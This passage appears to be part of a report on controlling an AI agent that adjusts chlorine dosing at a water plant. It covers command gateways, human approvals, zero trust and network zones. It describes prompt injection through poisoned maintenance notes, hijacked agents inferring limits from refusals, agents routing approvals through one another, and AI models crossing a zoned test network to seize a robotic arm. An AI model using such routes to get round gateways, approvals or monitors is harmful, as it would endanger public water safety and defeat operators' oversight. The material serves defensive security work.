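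Jing also tried a simpler alternative, instructing a model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let through 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. A request for confirmation again counted as letting the attack through. The samples differ from those in the main test, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to support the central claim that limits belong outside the model.

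Testing also found four defects that design reviews had missed. In one version, the gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could obtain approval and then swap the file. In another, an approval could be reused. Equivalent defects at the water plant would let an operator's approval of 1.6 also allow 0.6, or still work a month later.

Jing's tests ran on one Windows PC, not on industrial equipment, and the attacks targeted files and system commands. A gateway that accepts only one tag and one number gives an attacker far fewer ways to disguise an attack, but a fixed format is not enough. A version of Jing's system that accepted only structured requests still let through 22.2 per cent of the 18 attacks that applied to it. Joo and Kim did use industrial equipment, but nobody attacked it. Penkov and colleagues did not attack their own safety layer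 either, though they cite a trapped-ion physics experiment whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own filter and found that its static checks could be evaded. That experiment used laboratory equipment, so how well a gateway protects an industrial process from a determined attacker is still largely a matter of inference.

### Limits for every operating state

Engineers have to write limits for every state the plant can be in, and a badly placed limit can block correct proposals. In Rosenthal's simulation, the normal purity target and the upper safety limit for one product were both 99 per cent. The ordinary controller often settled slightly above the target, which the gateway treated as a violation. In one otherwise trouble-free operating state, the gateway rejected the agent's first proposal in all 50 runs, although the proposal was the correct target. The gateway had no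 earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended there.

This overlap between target and limit accounted for 534 of the gateway's 590 interventions. The gateway still replaced a wrong target with the right one in 318 of the 590 cases. But operators who see a gateway refuse correct settings will probably want to loosen its limits, and they may loosen the wrong ones.

The water plant might need separate limits for summer and winter, for low flow at night, for filter cleaning and for times when a technician is servicing the analyser. Somebody has to gather this knowledge from diagrams, interlock lists and fault records. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, this is the largest part of the effort of deploying such an agent, and people still have to review the safety-critical parts. The tutorial treats it as work done once per plant.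 That seems optimistic, because a later change to the plant, such as a new pump, may make an existing limit wrong.

Limiting the tasks an agent is given can help as much as limiting the values it can set. Rosenthal compared the agent, without the gateway, with model predictive control, standard software that plans ahead using equations of the process. When the column started far from its target, the agent's accumulated error was about 2.8 times smaller than the standard controller's. When the agent had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times larger than the controller's, or roughly twice as large with a second model. Rosenthal recommends leaving routine regulation to the standard controller and using the agent only where the plant needs a new plan. At the waterworks, the agent would choose setpoints and leave the pump speed to the PLC.

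### Approvals and tired approvers

Most supporters would keep people involved in some decisions. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose sending high-impact, low-confidence or irreversible actions to a human reviewer. They designed the scheme for security teams in finance and do not claim to have validated it in production, but a plant could use the same criteria to decide which actions need review.

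Sorting is necessary because there are so many requests. An agent that proposes a setpoint every hour makes 8,760 proposals a year. An operator who has to approve them all will soon only glance at them, as in the advisory design, but here a click adjusts the pump. If the operator sees only proposals that exceed the cumulative limit, there might be a few a month, each unusual enough to deserve some thought. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that people tend to reject or disable security measures that burden them too much. Theirs is a position paper with no measurements of approvers, so it gives no figure for how many requests a day are too many.

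Low confidence is a weak trigger for review if the agent supplies the confidence score, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it report a score that avoids review. The size of a change and the state of the plant are better triggers because the gateway can check both directly. A second agent should not give approvals without other safeguards, since agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through one another, according to an industry analysis cited by Jing.

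Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. In Jing's system, an unanswered request expires as a refusal. This is a sensible default for the water plant, but on a hot evening it leaves the chlorine dose unchanged until an operator responds, which brings back some of the delay the manager wanted to remove.

### The gateway as a target

The gateway holds the credentials that can write to the PLC, so an intruder who takes it over can skip the checks, or quietly widen the limits so that the agent issues commands they would have blocked. The gateway is also a path back into the control network, which advocates of the data diode want to avoid.

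Supporters reply that a gateway can be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly. Jing's consists of 1,635 lines of Python and a file of 17 rules. Jing also stored fingerprints of the code and the rules file (short values computed from their contents) where the agent could not write, so that any later change could be detected. A gateway for one chlorine setpoint could be smaller still. The engineers could also program the PLC to reject any setpoint outside 0.5 to 2.0. The PLC would then enforce the range even if an intruder controlled the gateway, but it would enforce the rate limit only if the engineers programmed that in too.

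Refusals also reveal what the gateway allows. Joo and Kim did not tell their agents which setpoint was open or what its limits were, but the agents worked out both from the gateway's refusals. A hijacked agent could do the same and then stay just inside the limits. The limits therefore have to be safe even if an attacker knows them, and repeated refusals should probably trigger an alarm. In Joo and Kim's trial, five refusals in a row ended the run.

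### The safety system behind the gateway

The chlorine level can be wrong even when a command passes every check, perhaps because the PLC has failed or its analyser has drifted. A safety instrumented system protects against some of these failures because it responds to the process rather than to commands. At the plant, the second analyser and its relay might stop the dosing pump when chlorine exceeds 3.0 milligrams per litre, regardless of the PLC's setpoint or who sent it. The gateway's setpoint limit of 2.0 milligrams per litre leaves room for ordinary fluctuations below that threshold.

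The relay is a backstop only if the gateway and the agent cannot reach it, so no network path should lead to its trip point. Interlocks inside the ordinary control software are useful but less independent. The interlocks that Penkov and colleagues describe apply equally to the operator's panel and the agent, but they are in the same application as the agent's permission checks, so one fault could disable both. An attacker may also target the safety system, but if it is properly separate, that requires another successful attack.

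If an agent lets the chlorine drift down to 0.5, the relay never trips, because it guards only against too much chlorine. The engineers would need a second trip that closes the outlet valve of the treated-water tank when chlorine is too low. They would have to base its limit on how much chlorine the water loses on the way to the last house, in both summer and winter. They would also need enough clean water stored beyond the valve to supply the town while someone finds the fault.

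## The case for assuming a breach and checking every request

Data diodes and command gateways each guard one way into the plant, and supporters of zero trust worry about an intruder who finds another way in. CISA notes that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so malware on a contractor's laptop could write a setpoint of 0.2 milligrams per litre directly to the water plant's PLC.

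Supporters of this approach plan as if an intruder were already inside, and they want the plant to check who is making each request and whether they are authorised to make it. Some attacks will still get past these checks, so the plant must be able to keep the water safe after a defence has failed.

### Why an intruder may already be inside

*Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes a roughly nine-month intrusion at a Massachusetts utility in 2023. It attributes the intrusion to Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation backed by the Chinese state, which copied data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Volt Typhoon works mostly with administrative tools already on its victims' computers, so a scanner for known malware has little to find.

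Less patient intruders are common too. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, 34 per cent reported an incident in the past year, up from 22 per cent (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Detection also slowed. Organisations caught 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours, compared with more than half in each of the two previous years (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

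Many networks are also not fully isolated. The security vendor Forescout found full isolation in only 13 per cent of OT network segments (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). Attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the affected devices were exposed to the internet and had default passwords or none.

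This evidence does not show that an intruder is inside any particular waterworks, and about two thirds of the SANS respondents did not report an incident. But only 13 per cent said they had full visibility across their office and industrial networks, so a year without a detected incident is weak evidence that a network is free of intruders. Assuming a breach is a planning rule, like assuming that a pump will eventually fail.

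### What changes outside the office

Zero trust developed in office IT, and CISA's April 2026 guide calls its blanket application to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible". Office security teams often scan a network by sending test messages to every device on it. In a plant this can knock an old controller offline, so the guide generally favours passive monitoring, which only listens. The software that watches office computers for attacks may not run on a controller at all. Installing it can also break the terms of the warranty, and most products need a connection to the vendor's servers. Automatic blocking may also stop something that safety depends on.

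The guide keeps the underlying principles. Operators should know what devices they have, give each account only the permissions it needs, and monitor the network continuously. They should divide the network into zones that can each run without outside networks, and sometimes into much smaller groups of devices (microsegmentation). Changes to the security rules go through the same engineering and safety reviews as any other change to the plant, with a full backup before and after.

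This is advice written mainly for US government organisations. The Pentagon has its own list of 105 zero trust activities for OT, but Capra and colleagues say the Pentagon does not expect most sites to complete all of them. The draft revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 November, also covers zero trust.

### One request, checked at every step

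CISA's guide covers people, vendors and devices rather than AI agents, but its advice extends to agents fairly naturally. Suppose at seven on a hot evening the plant's agent requests an increase in the chlorine setpoint from 1.3 to 1.4.

The agent's account on the business network gives it no access to the plant. The guide advises against any direct link between the office and OT identity systems, because an intruder who steals a password in the office could otherwise use it on the control network. Compromised credentials shared between IT and OT featured in 31 per cent of the incidents in the SANS survey. The agent's scaffolding therefore contacts a separate OT identity service, which the plant keeps in the OT DMZ, and authenticates with a key that never appears in the model's text. The service issues a credential that expires after ten minutes and permits only writing the chlorine setpoint.

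With this credential the agent connects to a jump host, a hardened and closely monitored computer in the OT DMZ that is the only entry point for remote access. A single, well-protected entry point makes sense because half of the incidents in the 2025 SANS survey began with unauthorised access from outside. The jump host also adds authentication for devices that have none of their own.

The jump host admits the agent only during a window the plant has opened. The guide's term for this is just-in-time access, and many operators already use it to confine vendors to agreed maintenance periods. The guide also calls for multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity) whenever someone outside the OT network uses a privileged account. An agent can't read a code from a phone, but the operator could open the evening's window from the control room before going home at six, and their physical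 presence would serve as the second factor.

The jump host passes the request to the command gateway, which checks the value as usual and writes 1.4 to the PLC. After the session closes, the jump host sends a recording of it out of the control network to storage that cannot send anything back.

These checks work well against someone who steals a credential. A credential copied at 7:05 is useless by 7:15, and it only ever permitted a change to one setpoint. The checks are much weaker against an intruder who stays on the agent's server, because the intruder can request a new credential whenever the agent could.

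Checking the account, time window and setpoint of each request does not protect against prompt injection. If a poisoned note leads the agent to propose a value of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the request still comes from the right account, in the right window, for the right setpoint. The plant still needs the gateway to check the requested value against its limits.

### Why the agent needs its own account

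Letting the agent log in as the operator would be simpler, especially since staff at some plants already share accounts, but the agent could then do everything the operator can, including stopping the dosing pump. If the setpoint fell to 0.2, engineers could not tell from the records whether the operator or the agent had changed it. They also couldn't shut the agent out without locking out the operator.

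The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and continuously authenticating its interactions, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Detailed practice is still developing. NIST did not publish the second post in its series on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), until October.

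A separate account shows which software is connecting, but not whether somebody has changed the model or the standing instructions behind it.

### When the identity service fails

Every new check can also fail. If the identity service crashes while the chlorine level is falling, the operator on call must still be able to raise the dose. In its guide, CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable and asks for documented procedures. These may include break-glass accounts, which are short-lived, strictly audited and used only in an emergency.

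An emergency account is no help if it depends on the identity service that has just failed. At the water plant, the password could be kept in a sealed envelope in the control room and work only on the local operator screen, which would check it without contacting any other computer. Using the password would set off an alarm, because an attacker might crash the identity service on purpose, hoping that staff will fall back on a less protected account. Engineers would change the password after each use.

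The agent should have no emergency account. If it loses access, the PLC keeps holding the current setpoint, which is usually harmless for a few hours. An operator who loses access during a fault may be unable to protect the public, so operators should still be able to get in when a failure locks the agent out.

### Planning for a defence that fails

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that companies should be able to see what is happening on their control networks before they add more AI. After an incident, engineers need to find out whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. Many can't, because their companies monitor only the office network or have recorded too little. An AI agent adds another possible cause. Lee also wants operators to keep the ability to run their plants without AI, in case their AI supplier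 disappears overnight.

Robert M. Lee, chief executive of Dragos, reports that organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. Some of the gap probably has other causes, since a company that can afford thorough monitoring can usually afford more staff and better backups. His point about finding the cause of an incident is convincing without the figures. If nobody recorded which account changed the setpoint, the plant has no good basis for deciding whether to reconnect the agent.

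The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, applies a similar argument to national policy. Drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, it makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, and it proposes making the ability to keep operating through disruption a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition has commercial interests. Its founding members were Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, according to Nozomi Networks' *Cybersecurity Leaders Launch Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition* (2022). Such companies stand to gain from the use of AI-enabled defences in OT, which is one of the report's three themes.

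The coalition also cites the SANS finding that 15 per cent of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they could partially sustain it, and 40 per cent did not know. At most about 11 per cent said they could not do it at all, so more respondents were unsure than said they were unable. Senior executives were far more confident in a separate SANS survey, where every one who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. But Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives responded. Seven vendors, including Dragos and Claroty, sponsored the research.

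The question put to practitioners was also about losing the central control system, which is much worse than losing an agent. If the water plant disconnects its agent, the PLC still runs the pump and the operator still has a screen. The 15 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to switch off an agent. The figure is relevant when an intruder has reached the control system itself, through the agent or by any other route.

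### Disconnecting the agent

CISA's guide asks operators to decide in advance when and where they will disconnect a system, and to name the people authorised to do it. At the water plant, the procedure might look like this:

1. An authorised person turns off the agent's write access at the command gateway. This comes first because it stops new commands even if an intruder still controls the agent's server.
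2. Staff end any open session on the jump host, cancel the agent's credentials and delete proposals that are waiting for approval. Cancelling the credentials alone might leave an open session running.
3. The operator enters a setpoint from a printed table for the season and tests a water sample by hand. Otherwise the PLC would go on holding the agent's last value, which may be the wrong one.
4. Engineers copy the agent's memory, instructions and logs before anyone restarts or wipes it.
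5. If the PLC or the operator screen is also suspect, staff switch the dosing pump to local manual control, set its speed themselves and test the water at short intervals.

The first four steps return the plant to conventional control and could take a few minutes. The fifth is manual operation, which needs people on site around the clock. A small waterworks might struggle to sustain it for even two days.

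The guide warns that abruptly cutting network links can disrupt a process or cause a safety incident, so security staff need to agree with operators beforehand which functions can continue without a given link, and for how long. For example, if the only copy of the seasonal table is on the business network, an operator who loses that network has to guess the table's values.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening the agent's containment before it returns. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, but it suits a waterworks equally well. CISA's guide also recommends comparing the program running in each controller with a trusted backup. The plant could then bring the agent back in an advisory role for a few weeks before restoring its write access.

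SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Zorz reports that executives' exercises more often require the office IT security team to take part (83 per cent) than plant managers and frontline staff (58 per cent). The water plant could switch its agent off for a week every few months, which would test the procedure and keep the operators used to choosing setpoints themselves.

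### Urgent work

The delay from zero trust's checks is hardly a problem for the agent, because it changes a setpoint at most once an hour and software can check a credential in well under a second. Critics' fear that the checks will get in the way when time is short would apply more to an agent that balanced car chargers every few seconds. That agent could not wait for a new access window each time, so it would need one long window, which an intruder could also use.

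People feel the delays more. A pump technician called out at night may have to wait for someone to approve access, and after a few such nights may leave a private modem connected to the pump. CISA's guide warns that just-in-time access must be quick enough that staff don't set up unofficial workarounds.

The evidence on how often checks delay urgent work is thin. In a survey of more than 100 federal IT and security leaders cited by Capra and colleagues, only 19 per cent named uptime requirements among their two biggest barriers to zero trust in OT. Operators might have answered differently. Capra and colleagues also work for Booz Allen, which sells help with zero trust projects.

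### Devices that cannot check anyone

Old equipment is a more serious problem, and 56 per cent of the same respondents named it as a top barrier. If the water plant's PLC is too old to run authentication software, the credential, the jump host and the access window can only block a command before it reaches the PLC. The PLC cannot check who sent an instruction to change a setpoint, so it would execute the same instruction from the contractor's laptop.

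CISA's guide recommends compensating controls in such cases, including tighter segmentation, separate monitoring and physical safeguards such as locks. It also advises buying more secure equipment when the old devices wear out. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, considers such advice sound but 15 or 20 years late. In comments published by The IT Nerd, he says some old systems are hard to replace and others can't even be isolated without serious operational problems.

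An old PLC cannot fully meet the zero-trust rule that a device's network location is no reason to trust it. Engineers can put the PLC and the gateway on a small, separate network and lock the cabinet, which leaves an intruder far fewer places from which to send a command. But the PLC will still carry out commands from anything that can reach it on that network.

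## Whether network zones contain a compromised agent

The water plant's old PLC carries out commands from any machine that can reach it, so its safety depends on network zones keeping the number of those machines small. If an intruder takes over the agent's server, well-designed zones should let them connect to only a handful of other computers, none of which controls the pump.

Zones also delay intruders. An intruder who has to break into three more machines before reaching the PLC is more likely to set off an alarm. The length of the delay is uncertain, because an AI model has now crossed a zoned test network in minutes.

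### Zones, conduits and security levels

The model of zones joined by conduits comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. NCSC recommends the model as a way to draw clear trust boundaries. It is useful in practice because somebody has to list every path between zones, and the firewalls can then block everything else.

The standards also define four security levels by the threat each should resist. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, such as a technician connecting to the wrong controller. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple tools, few resources and general computer skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation.

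The plant's owner chooses a target level for each zone, then compares it with the level the zone actually achieves. Part 3-2 of the series describes the risk assessment behind that choice. At the water plant it might go like this:

1. The engineers define the system under review, here everything that measures, sets or records chlorine, including the agent.
2. They estimate the worst result of a successful attack on it. For the dosing PLC, that is unsafe water reaching the town.
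3. They group the assets into zones and list the conduits.
4. For each zone, they examine threats, weaknesses and likelihoods in more detail and compare the risk with what the owner can tolerate.
5. They set a target level, check what the zone achieves now and add protection if it falls short.

The standard gives no formula for the fifth step, so two competent teams could choose different targets for the same plant. Suppose this team chooses level 3 for the controllers and the command gateway, and level 2 for the agent. The old PLC cannot authenticate anyone, so it falls well short of level 3 and the engineers have to add protection around it. A target can also differ by type of requirement. The controllers might need level 3 for restricting data flow but only level 1 for confidentiality, because a leaked chlorine reading does little harm.

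These definitions use an attacker's skill and resources to measure how dangerous the attacker is, and AI makes that measure less reliable. A small waterworks might have chosen level 2 because people with expertise in control systems were unlikely to attack it. It should probably reconsider, since an attacker can now get much of that expertise from a model.

### A zone for each part of the agent

The parts of the agent need different protection, so they belong in different zones. The server that runs the agent's scaffolding and stores its memory also handles text from maintenance notes, so engineers should expect that someone will eventually get hostile instructions into it. This server has its own zone beside the business network. The memory can stay there because what the agent saves from a note is no more trustworthy than the note itself.

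The model can run on a local server or in a vendor's cloud. A local server can answer the agent without an internet connection, but the plant has to maintain the server. A cloud model needs a permanent connection out of the site, which an intruder could also use to send plant data out. A firewall rule that allows only the vendor's address may not prevent this, because the intruder may have an account with the same vendor.

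Each of the agent's three tools runs on a small server in its own zone, so the machine that processes contractors' notes is separate from the one that submits proposals. Only the proposal tool can reach the credential store, which signs login requests but never releases the key. An intruder on that tool's server can therefore misuse the key while they are there but cannot copy it.

The OT DMZ contains the historian replica, the OT identity service and the jump host that admits remote users. The command gateway has a zone on the plant side, because it can write to the dosing PLC. The control zone contains the PLCs, the plant historian and the operator's screen. The second analyser and its safety relay have no network connection.

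The agent then needs only these paths:

| Opens the connection | Accepts it | Protocol | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's server | Model server | HTTPS | Send text and receive the model's output |
| Agent's server | Three tool servers | HTTPS | Call a tool |
| Notes tool | Maintenance notes server | HTTPS, read only | Search the notes |
| Readings tool | Historian replica | HTTPS, read only | Fetch chlorine, pump and temperature readings |
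| Proposal tool | Credential store | HTTPS | Have a login request signed |
| Proposal tool | Identity service and jump host | HTTPS | Obtain a ten-minute credential and leave a proposal |
| Command gateway | Jump host | HTTPS | Collect waiting proposals |
| Command gateway | Dosing PLC | Modbus | Write the chlorine setpoint and read it back |
| Plant historian | Historian replica | One-way transfer through a data diode | Copy readings out |

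The gateway fetches proposals from the jump host, so the jump host never has to open a connection to the gateway. This follows the NCSC's advice that every connection across the OT boundary should start from inside, so that no machine on the plant side has to accept connections from outside. An intruder scanning from the OT DMZ would find nothing to connect to. But the content of a proposal still travels inward, and the gateway has to treat it as untrusted.

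Modbus, an old industrial protocol with no authentication, is used only on the short link between the gateway and the PLC. The NCSC wants operators to confine such protocols to isolated OT segments and to use secure protocols such as HTTPS to exchange data with business systems.

Firewalls block any traffic not listed in the table or in a similar list for the plant's other systems. NCSC expects, at a minimum, fixed rules between zones that set which addresses may communicate and over which services. More capable firewalls also track open connections and allow a reply only if it belongs to a session that a permitted machine started.

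### What the agent's server can reach

Suppose an intruder takes over the agent's server in a plant with 39 other machines. Nine of these are in the control zone: six PLCs, the operator's screen, the plant historian and a workstation for programming the PLCs. The other 30 are 20 office computers, the notes server, three tool servers, the model server, the credential store, three machines in the OT DMZ and the gateway.

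| | Flat network | Zoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Machines the intruder can connect to | 39 | 4 |
| PLCs among them | 6 | 0 |
| Settings they can change without another break-in | Any setting in six unprotected PLCs | One setpoint, within the gateway's limits |
| Further machines to take over before writing to the dosing PLC directly | 0 | 3 |

On the zoned network, the four machines are the model server and the three tool servers. To escape the gateway's limits, the intruder would have to take over the proposal tool's server, then the jump host, then the gateway. There may be other routes. For instance, the notes tool leads to the notes server, which shares a network with 20 office computers, and an engineer may have saved a useful password on one of them.

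Flat or partly flat networks are common enough to make the comparison realistic. Kovacs reports that Forescout found OT devices often share network segments with other company equipment.

The jump host is the weakest point in the count because vendors also use it. An intruder who took it over could reach whatever equipment a vendor was servicing at the time. NCSC recommends a shared entry point for vendors, since one well-maintained system is easier to secure and monitor than several improvised ones. It also warns that devices that many assets communicate through are valuable targets. For an agent that connects every hour, a separate entry point is probably worth the extra maintenance, because that entry point needs to lead only to the gateway.

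Zones also make it easier to disconnect the agent. NCSC says that on a flat network, isolation is largely limited to removing all the site's external connections. The operator of a zoned site can close one path and leave the others open. An operator who can cut off the agent without losing the pump vendor's support is likely to act sooner on a doubtful alarm.

### Read and write rights for single data points

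Microsegmentation can isolate individual devices, services or protocols. In NCSC's example, a sensor may communicate with its own controller but not with anything else in the zone. If someone compromised the water plant's networked chlorine analyser, they could send false readings to the dosing PLC but not connect to the PLC that runs the filters.

Engineers can set limits inside a PLC as well. Modbus organises a PLC's data into numbered locations and uses different codes for reading and writing them. Some firewalls can inspect these messages, a technique called deep packet inspection, and allow or block each one according to its code and location. At the water plant, the rules for the dosing PLC might be:

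| Data point | Command gateway | Operator's screen | Plant historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine reading | Read | Read | Read |
| Chlorine setpoint | Read and write | Read and write | Read |
| Pump start and stop | No access | Read and write | Read |
| PLC program | No access | No access | No access |

With these rules, an intruder who took over the gateway couldn't stop the pump or rewrite the PLC's program. The intruder could still change the setpoint, limited only by any range the engineers had programmed into the PLC. Some newer equipment uses OPC UA, a protocol that lets the device itself enforce separate read and write permissions for each data point instead of relying on a firewall.

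Someone has to review such detailed firewall rules whenever an engineer changes the PLC's program. If an update moves the setpoint to a new location, the firewall will block legitimate changes to it and still allow the gateway to write to the old location, which may now control something else.

Encryption also complicates inspection, because a firewall must decrypt a message to determine whether it is a read or a write. NCSC points out that any device that decrypts traffic must be highly trusted, because an intruder who compromises it can undermine the traffic's confidentiality and integrity.

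Many organisations have not fully segmented their networks. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) cites its survey from the previous year, in which 79 per cent of security professionals called segmentation a top priority but only 33 per cent had fully implemented both large zones and microsegmentation. Cisco sells segmentation products, and the survey was not specific to OT. Plants with old controllers may well be further behind.

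### A harmful command on a permitted path

Like the credential checks, these rules do not stop a harmful command that looks normal. If a poisoned note leads the agent to propose 1.2 on a hot evening when the water needs more chlorine, all the messages between the note and the PLC have an approved source, destination and purpose, so every firewall lets them through.

Firewalls can check the contents of traffic as well as addresses. NCSC recommends validating the structure and values of data at important boundaries, such as in front of a PLC, and accepting only data that matches a known good pattern. Such a rule would block a chlorine setpoint of 0.2 but not one of 1.2, which is wrong only because of the weather. To reject 1.2, the firewall would need data on the water temperature and how quickly chlorine is breaking down in the pipes, and it would then be acting as a command gateway.

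Zones limit the damage from a poisoned note. The agent can affect only one setpoint, so the filters and the other five PLCs are safe from it. Zones do not protect that setpoint, which the agent was meant to influence.

Even a single permitted path can be dangerous. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a gateway for the supervisory control system in Booz Allen's test plant. As part of its normal work, the gateway kept authenticated sessions open to 14 control devices, including every programmable controller the attacking model had found. The model identified that anyone who controlled the gateway could send real commands to all 14 devices while also being able to "make the operator screens lie". A plant should therefore assess a conduit by everything that can be reached through it.

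### How AI models fared against zoned networks

Booz Allen's October 2026 test is the most direct evidence, because its laboratory in Virginia had the layered zones of a working factory. Pogorelec reports that the laboratory contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. It also had firewalls and endpoint tools, which monitor individual computers for signs of attack. The testers gave the AI models the network's address ranges but no engineering documents, code or guidance on industrial systems.

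The models met all eight objectives, and in the last test one of them took control of the robotic arm and moved it. They needed a person's approval before any physical action. One model got from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment prevented a remote motor start. But the models often switched methods or found another route. They relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so stronger passwords and restrictions on write commands might have slowed them further. Pogorelec notes that a skilled engineer could have taken the same steps, but that the work used to take several specialists and days.

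It is unclear whether anyone was on duty to act when the tools flagged something. The published time of 16 minutes comes from a single run on one network layout. Without a published time for the same model on a network without zones, readers cannot tell how much of the 16 minutes was due to the zones. Booz Allen sells cyber security services and has an interest in alarming results, but the test used real equipment and the models' methods were ordinary enough to make the results believable.

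The UK AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can attack simulated networks (cyber ranges) without human help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid advances in the leading models' cyber capabilities up to February 2026, and further jumps with two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The test conditions favour the models. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and do not penalise a model for setting off alerts. In a real plant, an alert might lead someone to disconnect the attacker partway through the attack.

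Booz Allen's test suggests that zones alone may not hold a capable attacker for long, but neither source shows how well a boundary would hold if someone were monitoring it. In May 2026, according to Pogorelec, the security company Dragos reported a real intrusion in which the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a water-sector system as a possible route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, but it is unclear whether segmentation was the reason.

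### The attack on Polish energy sites

An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 shows how intruders can get around zones, though nothing in the published analysis suggests that they used AI. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes attacks on the substations that connect renewable energy sites to the grid. These substations are usually unmanned, and the grid operator monitors and controls them remotely.

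CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds the case of a heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruders began at a wind farm, where one device served as both firewall and remote access point. The device was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Many of the attacked sites had segmented their networks, but the intruders had administrator rights on the device that enforced the segmentation. CERT Polska thinks they used those rights to obtain an account with access to every segment.

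From the wind farm, they reached a mobile router and, through it, a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network allowed any connected device to contact any other. One device, a controller at the heat and power plant, still had its default password and could also reach the plant's control systems.

The grid operator required all communication with the substation's control unit to use a particular serial protocol, and the wind farm complied. But no rule covered the router's administration interface, which had a separate connection to the wind farm's network. The list of conduits included the traffic the router was meant to carry but omitted this interface.

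The water plant could easily make the same mistake. Its table of conduits is complete only if it also shows how engineers log in to the firewalls, the jump host and the gateway. NCSC recommends administering equipment only from dedicated computers at least as trustworthy as the systems they manage. It suggests that administrators may need to be physically present to manage critical security controls. If the firewall could be administered only in person, an intruder on the agent's server could not try to log in to it.

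The intruders twice tried and failed to log in to the heat and power plant's main firewall, but by then they were already inside the network it protected. On 29 December they stopped several PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

The intruders began exploring the plant's network on 18 December, 11 days before the attack. The plant had plenty of time to find them, but when the turbine stopped, staff at first blamed an error by a contractor's engineers. The wait may have had little to do with how hard the network was to cross, because the intruders apparently wanted to strike several sites on the same day.

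CERT Polska recommends preventing devices on a private mobile network from contacting one another unless they need to. A plant that cannot check or influence the security of such a network should trust it no more than it trusts the internet. The same caution would suit a private link to an AI agent's vendor.

### Measuring how much time zones buy

Survey evidence is more encouraging but not very reliable. CISO Community's *OT security matures but visibility lags behind* describes a survey in which a quarter of respondents said that attackers had compromised both their IT and OT systems, down from 60 per cent in 2025. The article interprets this fall as a sign of better segmentation. But more respondents reported intrusions, with the share reporting between one and nine rising from 47 to 71 per cent. Segmentation projects are slow, so such a large change in one year may partly reflect a different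 mix of respondents or better detection of minor incidents that never came near the control network.

A controlled experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could build one test version of the water plant and connect it in three ways: as a flat network, with ordinary zones, and with zones plus read and write rights for each data point. In every run, the attacker would start with control of the agent's server and try to write a setpoint of 0.2 directly to the PLC. The researchers would mainly measure how long this took. Because some attacks would fail, they would stop every run after 48 hours. They would report the share of successful attacks and the median time, since an average would leave out the runs in which the defences worked best.

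Each layout should be tested with and without human defenders, because a plant's safety depends on whether staff can detect and stop an attack before it succeeds. For example, if an attack takes 10 minutes on the flat network and 40 on the zoned one, staff who need 35 minutes to notice the intruder and disconnect the agent would stop it only on the zoned network. The extra 30 minutes would make almost no difference if they needed a day. Zones may also shorten detection, because a blocked connection from the agent's server is an unusually clear warning sign.

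Treated water spends four hours in the tank, which also gives the water plant's staff time to act, but only if they know something is wrong. The researchers should therefore include runs in which the attacker also falsifies the operator's screen, and record whether anyone thinks to test the water by hand.

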